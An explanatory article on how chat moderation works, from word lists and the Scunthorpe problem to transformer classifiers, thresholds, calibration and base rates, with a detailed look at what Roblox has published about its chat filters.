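# How language models moderate chat by phrase and context, and why harmful exchanges still get through

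## From banned words to whole messages

Chat moderation is the screening of messages that people send one another in games, messaging apps and online communities. Human moderators cannot keep up with the volume, so software screens messages first, often before anyone else sees them. It may let a message through, hide part or all of it, warn the sender or refer the case to a person. Early software checked each word against a list of banned words. Many current systems use a transformer classifier, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it and outputs a probability for each kind of violation. It can detect a threat that contains no offensive word, and some versions also use earlier messages as context. Harmful exchanges still get through, and it is hard to establish how often.

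### Word lists, patterns and exceptions

A word-level filter checks each word, or string of letters, against a list of banned ones. The simplest version converts the message to lower case, splits it at the spaces and looks up each piece. Discord, a chat platform where users run their own communities, offers moderators this type of filter. According to its help pages, a plain keyword has to match exactly, but an asterisk loosens the match, so banning "cat" with an asterisk in front also blocks "bobcat". A keyword can also be a phrase, according to Discord's developer reference, *Auto Moderation*, and the filter then acts only on the complete phrase.

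People who want to swear soon learn to misspell, and no list can include every misspelling. Moderators can shorten the list with regular expressions, which are patterns that each describe many strings. Discord gives the example of a pattern for the format of an email address, since no list could hold every address. In the usual notation, a full stop stands for any single character, so the pattern "h.te" matches "hate", "h4te" and "h*te". It also matches "white", because the last four letters fit the pattern. Moderators correct such errors with an allow list, a set of words that the filter must let through even if they match a blocked pattern. They usually discover which words belong on that list only after the filter has blocked them.

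Blocking innocent text because it contains a banned string is called the Scunthorpe problem, after the best-known case. When the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, a steel town in the north of England, could not open accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Smith (2016) recounts in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* that customer support told one resident that his town now had a different spelling for AOL's purposes. A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town "in order not to cause offense" while technicians worked on a fix. Twenty years later, Facebook let a band post about its Scunthorpe concert but would not let it pay to promote the post (Smith, 2016).

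*Taboo toponymy*, a post about such place names on the linguists' blog Language Log, attributes the danger to matching substrings, meaning letters inside a longer word, instead of whole words. A substring filter that swaps "ass" for "butt" turns "classic" into "clbuttic". Whole-word matching spares both "classic" and the town, but it misses any swear word that a user joins to a neighbouring word or spells with spaces between the letters. If the filter ignores spaces to catch the spaced-out spelling, it also finds banned strings across word boundaries and flags phrases like "as suspected".

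Filters also make the opposite error of missing harmful text that contains no banned word, and writing more patterns cannot fix this. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, describe the early filters as fast and needing little computing power, but blind to context, sarcasm and new slang, and therefore prone to both errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors by running a published lexicon of offensive words over HateCheck, a public suite of test sentences. One group of sentences was harmless but looked like hate, such as people quoting abuse to object to it or swearing for emphasis. Another group was hateful but contained no slur, profanity or explicit insult. In English, the lexicon flagged 52.7% of the harmless group and missed 60.7% of the hateful one, which is slightly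 worse than tossing a coin. A longer list did not help much. Restoring the very common words that the researchers had first removed from the lexicon reduced misses to 45.7% but raised false alarms to 70.2%.

The suite's designers chose sentences that would defeat a word list, so these error rates do not describe ordinary chat. Two of the three authors also work for Tuteliq, a company that sells harm detection and stands to gain if word lists look weak. But the trade-off between missed abuse and false alarms also exists outside the suite. Changing a list can reduce one error only by increasing the other, because the words that mark some of the abuse also occur in harmless speech. Word lists are still used as a first layer. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put one at the front of their own proposed system, where it catches the most blatant abuse in under a millisecond per message and leaves the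 rest to models.

### What a filter reads, judges and hides

People call newer filters "phrase-level" or "contextual", but neither term distinguishes three properties that can vary separately. The input window is the text a filter reads before it decides, such as one message, a few recent messages or a long history. The decision unit is what the filter judges harmful or not, which may be a word, phrase, message, conversation or user. The masked span is the text it hides from other users, for example behind hash signs.

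Two strangers are playing a game about building houses. Ana writes "love your house", and Ben answers "thanks, took me all week". Ana then asks "where do you live", and Ben replies "the blue one by the lake". They are talking about the game's map, so the exchange is harmless. In this example, the platform forbids requests for personal information (details that identify or locate a person), and its models act on any message whose probability of breaking that rule is above a threshold of 0.7. The scores below are invented, but the differences between the rows are typical.

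| Filter | Input window | Decision unit | Decision | Masked span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | One message | Each word | No word is on the list | Nothing |
| Single-message classifier | One message | The message | "where do you live" scores 0.85, the other lines under 0.1 | Ana's question |
| Conversation classifier | The new message, the earlier ones and their senders | The new message | "where do you live" scores 0.2 after the talk of building | Nothing |

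The single-message classifier makes a mistake here, but most people who saw that question alone would worry about it too. Suppose instead that Ana opens with "do you go to hillside school too", Ben answers "yeah year 6", and the last two lines stay the same. A child is now telling a stranger how to find his home. The word filter and the single-message classifier receive the same two lines as before, so their results don't change. The word filter passes both lines, while the single-message classifier hides the question but passes the answer, which gives the location away. Only the conversation classifier could tell the two exchanges apart, and it can't do so if its window covers just the last two messages, because they don't mention the school.

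Who is speaking matters as much as what came before. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old either by an adult stranger or by an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter that receives only the words must treat both messages alike, however capable its model is.

Some platforms document part of what their filters receive. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, requires developers who build games on it to filter any text that players enter. *Text filtering*, its guide for those developers, describes a function that takes one string of text and the account number of the person who wrote it, but not the preceding conversation. A developer who relies on this function alone therefore submits only one message at a time. The function's inputs don't show what Roblox's servers might add to the call or what its own chat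 system looks up.

The unit of text a filter judges limits how it can respond. A filter that judges each message separately can block a message before anyone sees it. When a filter judges a whole conversation, most of the messages have usually appeared already, so the practical responses are to hide the next one, alert a moderator or restrict an account. The text a filter hides can also differ from the unit it judges. On Discord, for example, a single banned word can block the entire message that contains it.

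### Why a mask does not reveal the filter

When a filter replaces all four words of Ana's question with hash signs, it is moderating at the phrase level, in the sense that the mask covers several words together. At least three mechanisms could produce the same hash signs, so they don't show that the filter understood the phrase. A list of banned phrases might include "where do you live". A model might estimate the probability that each word belongs to a harmful stretch, and all four words might exceed the threshold. Or a classifier might score the whole message, with a display rule that hides the entire message if the score exceeds the threshold. Matching against a list involves no interpretation, and none of the three mechanisms needs the previous line as input.

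*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) treats the masking of a whole phrase as a sign that the platform's filter is not purely keyword-based. That conclusion matches the company's own account, but it does not follow from the mask. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a system that combines rules, small specialised models and very large models, and players have seen the same hash signs whichever of them made the decision. In the company's own example, a warning about a monster contains a mild profanity or two, and the friend who needed the warning sees only hash signs. How much text the mask covers is a display choice, and the mask would look the same if a single listed word had triggered it. Since March 2026, it has been even harder to infer how the filter works from the displayed text, because Roblox now rewrites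 some profanity into acceptable wording, so "Hurry tf up!" may arrive as "Hurry up!". The displayed text can also depend on who is reading, since the developer function described in Roblox's guide can return text filtered for a particular user according to age and other details.

Someone who can send messages, rather than only read other people's, can run tests to narrow down which kind of filter a chat uses. If they put "hi, nice hat" before a blocked question about where someone lives, a whole-message classifier hides the greeting too, while a phrase list leaves it visible. Rewording the question as "whereabouts is your house" gets past a phrase list that lacks the new wording, but perhaps not past a model. If the same message is masked differently when the earlier lines change, that is evidence that the filter uses those lines.

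### Counting errors

Four counts describe how any filter performed on a set of messages. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 80 | 9,820 | 9,900 |
| Total | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |

The 20 harmful messages that the filter let through are false negatives, and the 80 harmless ones that it flagged are false positives. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is one minus recall, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 160, or 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.62 here. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful before filtering, here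 1%. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless at that prevalence because a filter that flags nothing would be right 99% of the time, the same as this one.

A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Other adjustments can have the same effect. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 100 messages from the game Dota 2. Adding five labelled examples to its instructions raised recall from 84.4% to 93.8% but lowered precision from 62.8% to 49.2%. A badly placed cut-off can also cause a system to miss harmful messages that its model scores correctly. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial detection service made by Tuteliq, in a study that the software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful cases from harmless ones,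 but its rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful cases.

Precision depends on the prevalence of harmful messages as well as on the filter, so published figures are easy to misread. If half of the 10,000 messages were harmful and the filter erred at the same rates on harmful and harmless messages, its precision would be 99% instead of 50%. Test sets are often half harmful, unlike chat. For social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access, Tuzhykov found a precision of 95.7% on a balanced English set. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates imply a precision of about 18%, and the study's own conservative lower bound is 8.3%. Recall does not depend on prevalence in the same way, but it also changes if the harmful messages on a platform are subtler than those in the test.

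Harmless messages that the filter removed are also easier to find than harmful ones that it missed. A user whose harmless message disappears can complain, and a platform can estimate precision by having people check a random sample of what the filter flagged. Nobody appeals a missed message, because the sender is content and the recipient may be a child who sees nothing wrong. User reports catch only the misses that a recipient recognises and chooses to report. To estimate the rest, someone has to search the messages that the filter let through, which in the table above means reading about 490 messages for each miss found. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), on how to test platforms' accuracy claims under the European Union's law on online services, gives 1 in 1,000 as a typical rate of missed violations. By the standard formula for random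 samples, estimating such a rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 labelled messages.

Few studies go that far, but even a modest random sample can change how well a moderation service appears to work. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines the moderation of public posts on the social network Bluesky. Precision was 0.837 on posts that the service had labelled, so anyone who checked only those posts would have thought it worked well. But on 1,000 posts drawn at random from everything that users published, recall was 0.222, so the service had flagged fewer than one in four of the harmful ones. The recall figure is less exact because it rests only on the harmful posts among those 1,000.

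Every such count depends on the decision unit and input window the annotators use. If a filter masks one line in each of ten harmful conversations, its recall is 100% when the unit is the conversation, but may be very low when the unit is the message. If annotators label each message on its own, they will mark "the blue one by the lake" as harmless in both versions of Ben's exchange, and the filter's decision to let it through will be counted as correct.

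## How a transformer classifier scores a chat message

"The blue one by the lake" reveals where Ben lives only if the lines before it show that he and Ana mean real houses. A transformer classifier, unlike a word list, can represent that dependence because its central operation recalculates the numbers that stand for each word from the other words in the input. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues adapted its encoder, the half that reads text, to many kinds of classification by adding one small output layer.

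### From letters to tokens

The software first splits the message into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of whole words and word fragments. Devlin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual encoder on which Roblox built its classifier for personal information, has about 250,000, according to *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). A common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one is split into fragments. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which BERT's vocabulary splits into "scroll" and "ing". Since the vocabulary includes very short fragments, the software can process almost any spelling, but it may not recognize a misspelling as the word the sender meant. For example, "tommorow" might become "tom", "mor" and "ow".

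Each token has a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The larger version of XLM-RoBERTa uses 1,024 numbers per token. "Ana blocked Ben" and "Ben blocked Ana" contain the same tokens in a different order, so the software also adds numbers that encode each token's position.

### How attention uses the other words

At this stage, "live" has the same token vector in "where do you live" as in "we go live at six". Attention separates the two meanings. The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called a query, a key and a value. To update "live", it takes the dot product of the query of "live" with the key of every token in the input, including its own. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The model then divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which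 raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these powers by their total. This produces positive weights that add up to one. The new vector for "live" is the average of all the tokens' values, using those weights.

Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ is the table of dot products for every pair of tokens.

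Suppose d is 64 and the dot products of "live" with "where", "do", "you" and itself are 16, 0, 8 and 8. Dividing by 8, the square root of d, gives 2, 0, 1 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. More than half of the updated vector for "live" comes from "where", which moves it towards the sense of living somewhere. Without the division, "where" would have received 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that such lopsided weights leave training almost no signal for improving them.

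A single calculation of this kind blends everything into one average, so the model runs several side by side, each with its own learned tables. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results. The larger XLM-RoBERTa has 24 layers, with 16 attention calculations in each, and 550 million learned numbers in total. Because it is an encoder, every token can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The calculation is the same whether two words belong to one message or to different ones. If the question about Hillside school is in the input, "lake" can draw on "school" just as "live" draws on "where", but whether it does depends on training.

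### From one vector to several probabilities

A filter needs one output for the whole message. Devlin and colleagues put a special start token in front of the text and used that token's final vector, which draws on all the other tokens, as a summary. They first pretrained the model by hiding 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and training it to predict them. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a particular task. For a chat filter, those would be messages that people have marked as threats, requests for personal information and so on. Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector means little before fine-tuning.

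For each kind of violation, the output layer multiplies the summary by a separate set of learned weights to get a raw score z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. A raw score of 1.73 becomes 0.85, the probability that the single-message classifier gave Ana's question, and −1.39 becomes 0.2, the probability that the question received after the talk of building. Each kind of violation has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and a message can score high as both a threat and a request for an address. The system acts on any probability that exceeds its threshold.

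A single vector has to represent the whole input, so detail can get lost, such as a worrying clause in a long, friendly conversation. The output also doesn't identify which words produced a high score, so a platform can use it to hide a whole message but needs another method to hide only part of one.

### Tagging each token instead

One such method classifies the final vector of every token. OpenAI (2026) released a model that does this, Privacy Filter, which finds eight categories of personal information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Each category has four tags, for the beginning, inside and end of a span and for a single-token span. With one more tag for ordinary text, the model produces 33 scores per token. Choosing the best tag for each token separately could produce an end tag with no beginning tag before it, so the software searches for the best-scoring sequence of tags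 that forms complete spans. In OpenAI's example, "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the software replaces the name and the address and leaves "lives at" readable. Users can adjust the search to start and continue spans more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision.

This works when the harm lies in a particular stretch of text. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, gives the example of "What school do you go to", a question that contains no personal data but that a safety team would want to know about. A tagger that marks only names and numbers would miss it. Roblox (2025) said it scores chat lines as a whole because users can arrange to meet on another platform without typing any of the details that such a tagger detects.

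Taggers can still use context and look for other things. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) describes ToxBuster, a model built for the games company Ubisoft that reads the earlier chat and tags the words of the current line as hate, threats, spam and other categories. Tagging the earlier lines too would be less useful for a live filter, because other players have already seen them. For that reason, Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues asked only whether the message about to appear was toxic, given the ones before it (*Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games*, 2025).

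### How the conversation enters the input

Developers can give a classifier conversational context by joining several chat lines into one string. Roblox has published the format for PII Classifier v2, its open model for detecting personally identifiable information. The string begins with a fixed instruction to detect abuse by a target speaker. The chat lines follow in order, with a separator token between them and a speaker label before each one. The label t marks the person being evaluated, and s1, s2 and so on mark the others in the order they first appear. To evaluate Ben, the software would label him t and Ana s1, and to evaluate Ana it would swap the labels and run the model again.

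These labels let the model distinguish a person who asks for an address from one who gives it. But they include no age, account history or relationship, so they do not distinguish an adult stranger from an older sibling. The model's three probabilities are for asking for personal information, giving it, and directing users off the platform. Each applies to t's behaviour in the whole string, so a high score does not show which of t's lines was responsible.

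The input can hold 512 tokens. When a conversation is longer, the software drops the oldest turns first and keeps the latest message. In the chat that Yang and colleagues collected from the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege, lines averaged 3.2 words. At about ten tokens a line, including the speaker label and separator, the window would hold around 50 lines. Matches in that collection averaged 69 lines, although the researchers deliberately included many busy ones. ToxBuster has the same limit and also removes the earliest lines first.

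This rule is reasonable because the newest message is the one that needs a decision. But if Ana asks about the school and fifty lines about the game follow, the input no longer includes her question when Ben describes his house. A longer window takes much more computation because attention compares every token with every other. An input of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 comparisons in each attention calculation, and one of 1,024 tokens requires about 1,050,000.

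Whoever runs the model also chooses which lines to submit. PII Classifier v2 accepts a single message on its own, but then it has no context. Roblox's sample conversation includes a reply sent after the target's message. A moderator reviewing a chat afterwards can include such replies, but they don't exist yet when a filter must decide before a message appears.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c_FP the cost of hiding a harmless message and c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Hiding the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is harmless with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Hiding is the cheaper choice when

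(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also allows for the good or bad consequences of correct decisions. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, calculate that if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.1. The threshold of 0.7 in Ana and Ben's game would suit a platform that considers wrongly hiding a message more than twice as bad as missing a request for a child's address, a position that would be hard to defend.

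For PII Classifier v2, Roblox recommends thresholds of 0.60 for asking for personal information, 0.55 for giving it and 0.10 for directing users off the platform. By the formula, 0.10 implies that missing an attempt to move someone elsewhere is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while 0.60 implies that blocking a harmless question is 1.5 times as bad as missing a request for personal information. Roblox may not have intended these ratios. Its model card reports benchmark results in terms of the best F1 score, and a model that seldom gives high scores for one label may need a low threshold to reach its best F1. Roblox gives no reason for the thresholds in the card, so they are weak evidence of the company's priorities.

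The formula also assumes calibrated scores. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the messages that score 0.7 are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on the same items from seven safety benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident. Rescaling each model's raw scores by a single fitted number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. The default cut-off also favored one type of error over the other, and which one it favored varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

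A classifier can be calibrated on its training data and still give probabilities that are far too high in live chat. Harmful messages are rare, so developers often train on sets in which about half of the examples are harmful. Elkan shows how to correct for this, assuming that the training data and live chat differ only in the proportion of harmful messages, and not in what harmful or harmless messages look like. The correction multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the live odds to the training odds. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one live message in a thousand is harmful, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, and the probability is about 0.9%. A platform that applied the cost formula to the uncorrected 0.9 would hide far more harmless messages than it intended.

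Some systems leave little room for adjustment. Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They usually generate the label as a word and do not directly output a probability for each class, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains, but software can use the probability of the generated word as a score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict produced scores that were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that output only a label had well-calibrated scores spread over the range, so its operators could move the threshold gradually.

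### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Suppose people send a million messages and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 and misses 100. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, it produces 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged messages are harmless. A 1% false positive rate is not unusually bad; Roblox used that rate when it measured the recall of the first version of PII Classifier.

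*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the same rates for fraud detection and shows that precision rises to 47% if the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall stays at 90%. Only a better model can achieve that, because raising an existing model's threshold also lowers recall. The table shows how moving the threshold would change the results for the million messages if the raw scores of harmful and harmless messages followed two bell curves of equal width.

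| False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 25 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 698 | 302 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 544 | 100 | 82% |

This platform would have to let more than half of the harmful messages through to make four out of five flags correct. The loss can be much worse with real scores, which don't follow neat curves. When Yang and colleagues set ToxBuster's threshold high enough for 90% precision on Rainbow Six Siege chat, it caught 14% of hate and harassment and 0.3% of threats. At 99% precision, it caught 2% of hate and harassment. Toxic lines made up about a third of that dataset, so the trade-off would be worse in chat where they are rare.

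*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on realistic data. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from a single day and covering eight languages and four countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 87.2% on HateCheck, the suite of test sentences on which the word list did badly, and 40% on datasets from earlier academic studies, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop must be due to the rarity of hateful tweets. The detectors also confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, which were far more common.

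Users notice false alarms more than one would expect from the rate per message. *FLAME* (2025) calculates that, with a 1% rate and independent errors, a chatbot's moderation system has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of raising at least one false alarm in five messages. In production, the share of chats with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, because most use of the chatbot was safe. Even so, a platform whose users chat all day has a strong reason to keep its threshold high.

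### Which messages the mechanism should miss

A threshold affects only which scores lead to action. The way a classifier calculates its scores suggests which harmful messages will score too low. These are predictions, and a real filter may have other layers that catch these messages.

A classifier should miss harm that depends on text outside its input window, because it doesn't receive that text. This could affect many messages. Schurger-Foy and colleagues found that half of the toxic messages in their Dota 2 sample were toxic only because of earlier messages, as were 89% in a Call of Duty sample that they had limited to matches with a lot of chat. The Call of Duty players also used voice chat, which a text classifier never receives. If the window is the cause of a miss, adding only the missing lines should raise the message's score. Catching harm that builds up over weeks would require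 a very long window or another system that adds up weak signals from many messages.

A long context window should improve detection mainly when the annotators who labeled the training data also read the conversation. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its annotators' judgments, so if they saw "the blue one by the lake" on its own, the model learns to give the line a low score whatever came before it. Yang and colleagues found that chat history brought no significant gain on a set of news comments, which they suggest may be because the annotators had not considered the context.

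Slurs and swear words are likely to have too much influence on the score. If most of the harmful examples in the training data contain them, a model can reduce its errors quickly by treating those words as the main sign of harm. It would then probably make the same two errors as a word list. Hu gives examples of both, though from general-purpose language models. Two models flagged a harmless statement that someone made about themselves, and another passed a statement that excluded a group of people without using a slur. Researchers can test whether a particular filter relies too heavily on slurs by replacing one with a neutral word, keeping the hostile meaning, and comparing the scores.

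Unusual spelling should lower scores because it breaks a familiar token into fragments that rarely appeared together in training. The surrounding words may still reveal the meaning, but game chat often has only two or three of them. In a random sample of 100 harmful lines that ToxBuster had missed, Yang and colleagues attributed 65 to misspelling and another 25 to implicit racism, sexism or ageism. Some misspellings are deliberate. A user whose message is blocked can keep rewording it until a version gets through, learning a little about the filter from each attempt. Roblox looks for users who got a message through after being blocked, and adds those messages to its training data. This helps with known tricks, but only after someone has succeeded with them.

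New slang is a different problem because its spelling may be ordinary. If players give a common word a new harmful meaning, its vector still reflects how people used it in the training data. Yang and colleagues state that ToxBuster will detect only the patterns of toxicity in its dataset. Pretraining on books or web pages also provides few examples of how players abbreviate and joke. Recall should therefore fall as chat moves further in time and style from the training data, unless developers keep retraining the model. To measure this, researchers would need to label new samples regularly, including messages that the filter let through.

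A chat filter has to decide before the recipient notices a delay, which limits the size of the model and the length of its input. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts the typical delay at half a second to five seconds for a large language model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised classifier on comparable hardware. Roitman also puts the large model's cost per decision at 40 to 400 times the classifier's. Roblox chose an encoder for PII Classifier to balance serving demands against quality. A small classifier will therefore probably miss some harmful messages that a larger model would catch from the same text. Researchers can estimate how many by running a larger model on a random sample of the messages the small one let through and having people check the ones it flags.

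## What platforms say their chat filters do

A company's own documents are the best public evidence of how its chat filter is designed, because the company knows how large its models are and what text they receive. They are weaker evidence of how well the filter works, because the company chooses which results to publish. Roblox is the best documented case. Since 2020 its engineers have described several generations of its text filter, mostly to explain how they made the models fast enough for live chat. Those explanations include some of the most useful facts about what text the filter receives.

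### The 2020 classifier and its cache

Roblox built a rules-based text filter more than a decade ago and still uses rules. In early 2019, its engineers began developing new classifiers by adapting BERT to the platform's text. BERT's standard version, which has 110 million parameters, took 330 milliseconds to classify one text on the company's benchmark, which was too slow, according to Roblox's 2020 engineering post *How We Scaled Bert To Serve 1+ Billion Daily Requests on CPUs*. The engineers switched to DistilBERT, a smaller model that runs about twice as fast. They also stopped padding every text to 128 tokens and stored the model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. These changes made classification 30 times faster. The live service could then answer more than 25,000 requests a second, with a median delay under 20 milliseconds.

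Roblox reported that making the classifier faster reduced its accuracy only slightly. DistilBERT's F1 score was within 1% of BERT's, and the 8-bit weights lowered it by less than another 1%. Roblox did not publish the F1 score, the recall, the threshold or the type of violation the classifier detected. Recall could have fallen more than the F1 score if precision rose.

The engineers also reduced the number of texts the model had to process. Their software kept the answers for a million texts in memory and reused an answer whenever the same text came in again, which happened in 40% of requests. They explained that this worked because "the model response for the same text input is always the ...".

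That sentence does not prove that the classifier read one message at a time, because a model that reads whole conversations also gives the same answer if it receives the same conversation twice. The hit rate is better evidence. Players constantly send messages like "ok" and "lol", so a million stored texts can cover a large share of single messages. If each text had included the five previous messages, a match would have required the same six messages in the same order, which could hardly have happened in 40% of requests. The classifier almost certainly used the context within a message but not the conversation around it. It also had no information about the sender, because the software looked up answers by the text's tokens alone. Whatever violation it was trained to find, it would have given "the blue one by the lake" the same score after Ana's question about Hillside school as after her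 compliment on a house in the game.

Abouelnagah (2024), an engineer at Roblox, confirms in *Roblox Guest Blog* that the company ran these models on chat "while in transit between chat participants", and adds that they were set up for inputs of 64 tokens. Several short chat lines would fit into 64 tokens, so the limit alone would have allowed some conversational context. By 2024, Roblox had moved to a more powerful transformer. Most inputs were still well within its limit, and the software split the rare longer ones into chunks, which the model scored separately. Abouelnagah does not specify whether the chunks overlap. If they don't, a threat that crosses the boundary between two chunks reaches the model in two parts.

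This evidence concerns only the models that checked messages in transit. Roblox may also have checked whole conversations afterward.

### From one line to a few

By July 2025, Roblox was filtering an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day with many models, each built for a different type of violation. These models can take in different amounts of chat, so a description of one may not apply to the others. The model for personal information received a request for every chat message, up to 370,000 a second at peak. A request can contain more than the new message. When Roblox released its PII Classifier in November 2025, about a year after putting it into use, it described the model's input as "a snippet of user chat lines".

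Matt Kaufman, the company's chief safety officer, had said something similar that August. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* reports him saying that the filters tended to look at a single line or a few lines. He considered this good for blocking profanity and abusive language but not suited to grooming, which develops over a long time. Roblox had built a separate system for grooming, called Sentinel. Neither Kaufman nor the November post specified how many lines the live filter reads. The downloadable second version of PII Classifier can take about 50 short lines, but Roblox may submit fewer in its own chat.

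Roblox's annual reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act are vaguer. The *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both state that the company's models "are able to consider the context" of potential violations. "Context" could mean the earlier conversation or only the rest of the message. Both reports also mention keyword lists and hash matching, in which software calculates a short code from a text and compares it with the codes of texts that moderators have already removed. Alongside its transformers, Roblox therefore still uses methods that need no context.

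### What the accuracy figures measure

The main results that Roblox has reported since 2025 differ in what they measure and on what data.

| Date | Reported result | Data | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 30% fewer false positives and 25% more detections of personal information | All supported languages | Starting rates and recall |
| July 2025 | Recall of the voice chat classifier 92% higher than in its first version, at a 1% false positive rate | Not stated | Recall of either version |
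| November 2025 | 98% recall for personal information, at a 1% false positive rate | Internal test set of English chat | Live threshold, and how Roblox chose the examples |
| March 2026 | 20-fold cut in false negatives for personal information | Not stated | Starting rate and language |

Only the 98% figure is a level of recall. The other results are changes from an unknown starting point, although we can calculate an upper limit for some of those starting points. If people tried to share personal information as often as before and the additional detections were correct, the older filter can't have caught more than 80% of attempts, since a 25% increase from 80% reaches 100%. By the same reasoning, the first voice classifier had a recall of at most 52%.

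None of these results includes recall for threats, hate speech or sexual messages in text chat. Roblox has probably measured it, because the company said in July 2025 that it uses AI only where both precision and recall are significantly higher than those of human moderators at scale.

The 98% figure comes from a test set of live chat that safety experts labelled, with more than one review per example. Roblox did not explain how it found the harmful examples. If a company searches for them among messages that its filters flagged or scored as uncertain, it will rarely find those that every filter missed, so the test will leave out many of the messages the filters are most likely to miss and overstate recall. Roblox did search this way for training data, partly by choosing chat lines with uncertain scores. A random sample of all chat would avoid the problem but require far more labelling. Roblox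 warned in July 2025 that a model can look good on an evaluation set that is too easy, "but it will break in production".

It is also unclear whether the live filter runs at the 1% false positive rate used in the test. At 6.1 billion messages a day, that rate would produce about 61 million false alarms. But Roblox reported detecting violations in as little as 0.01% of the text, audio and images that users posted between February and December 2024. Unless that share has since risen about a hundredfold, there are two likely explanations. The live filter may have a higher threshold for flagging messages than the test did, which would put its recall below 98%. Or the harmless examples in the test may be harder to classify than ordinary chat, so the same threshold would cause far fewer false alarms in practice. The 0.01% figure also doesn't measure how common violations are, because it leaves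 out those the filters missed.

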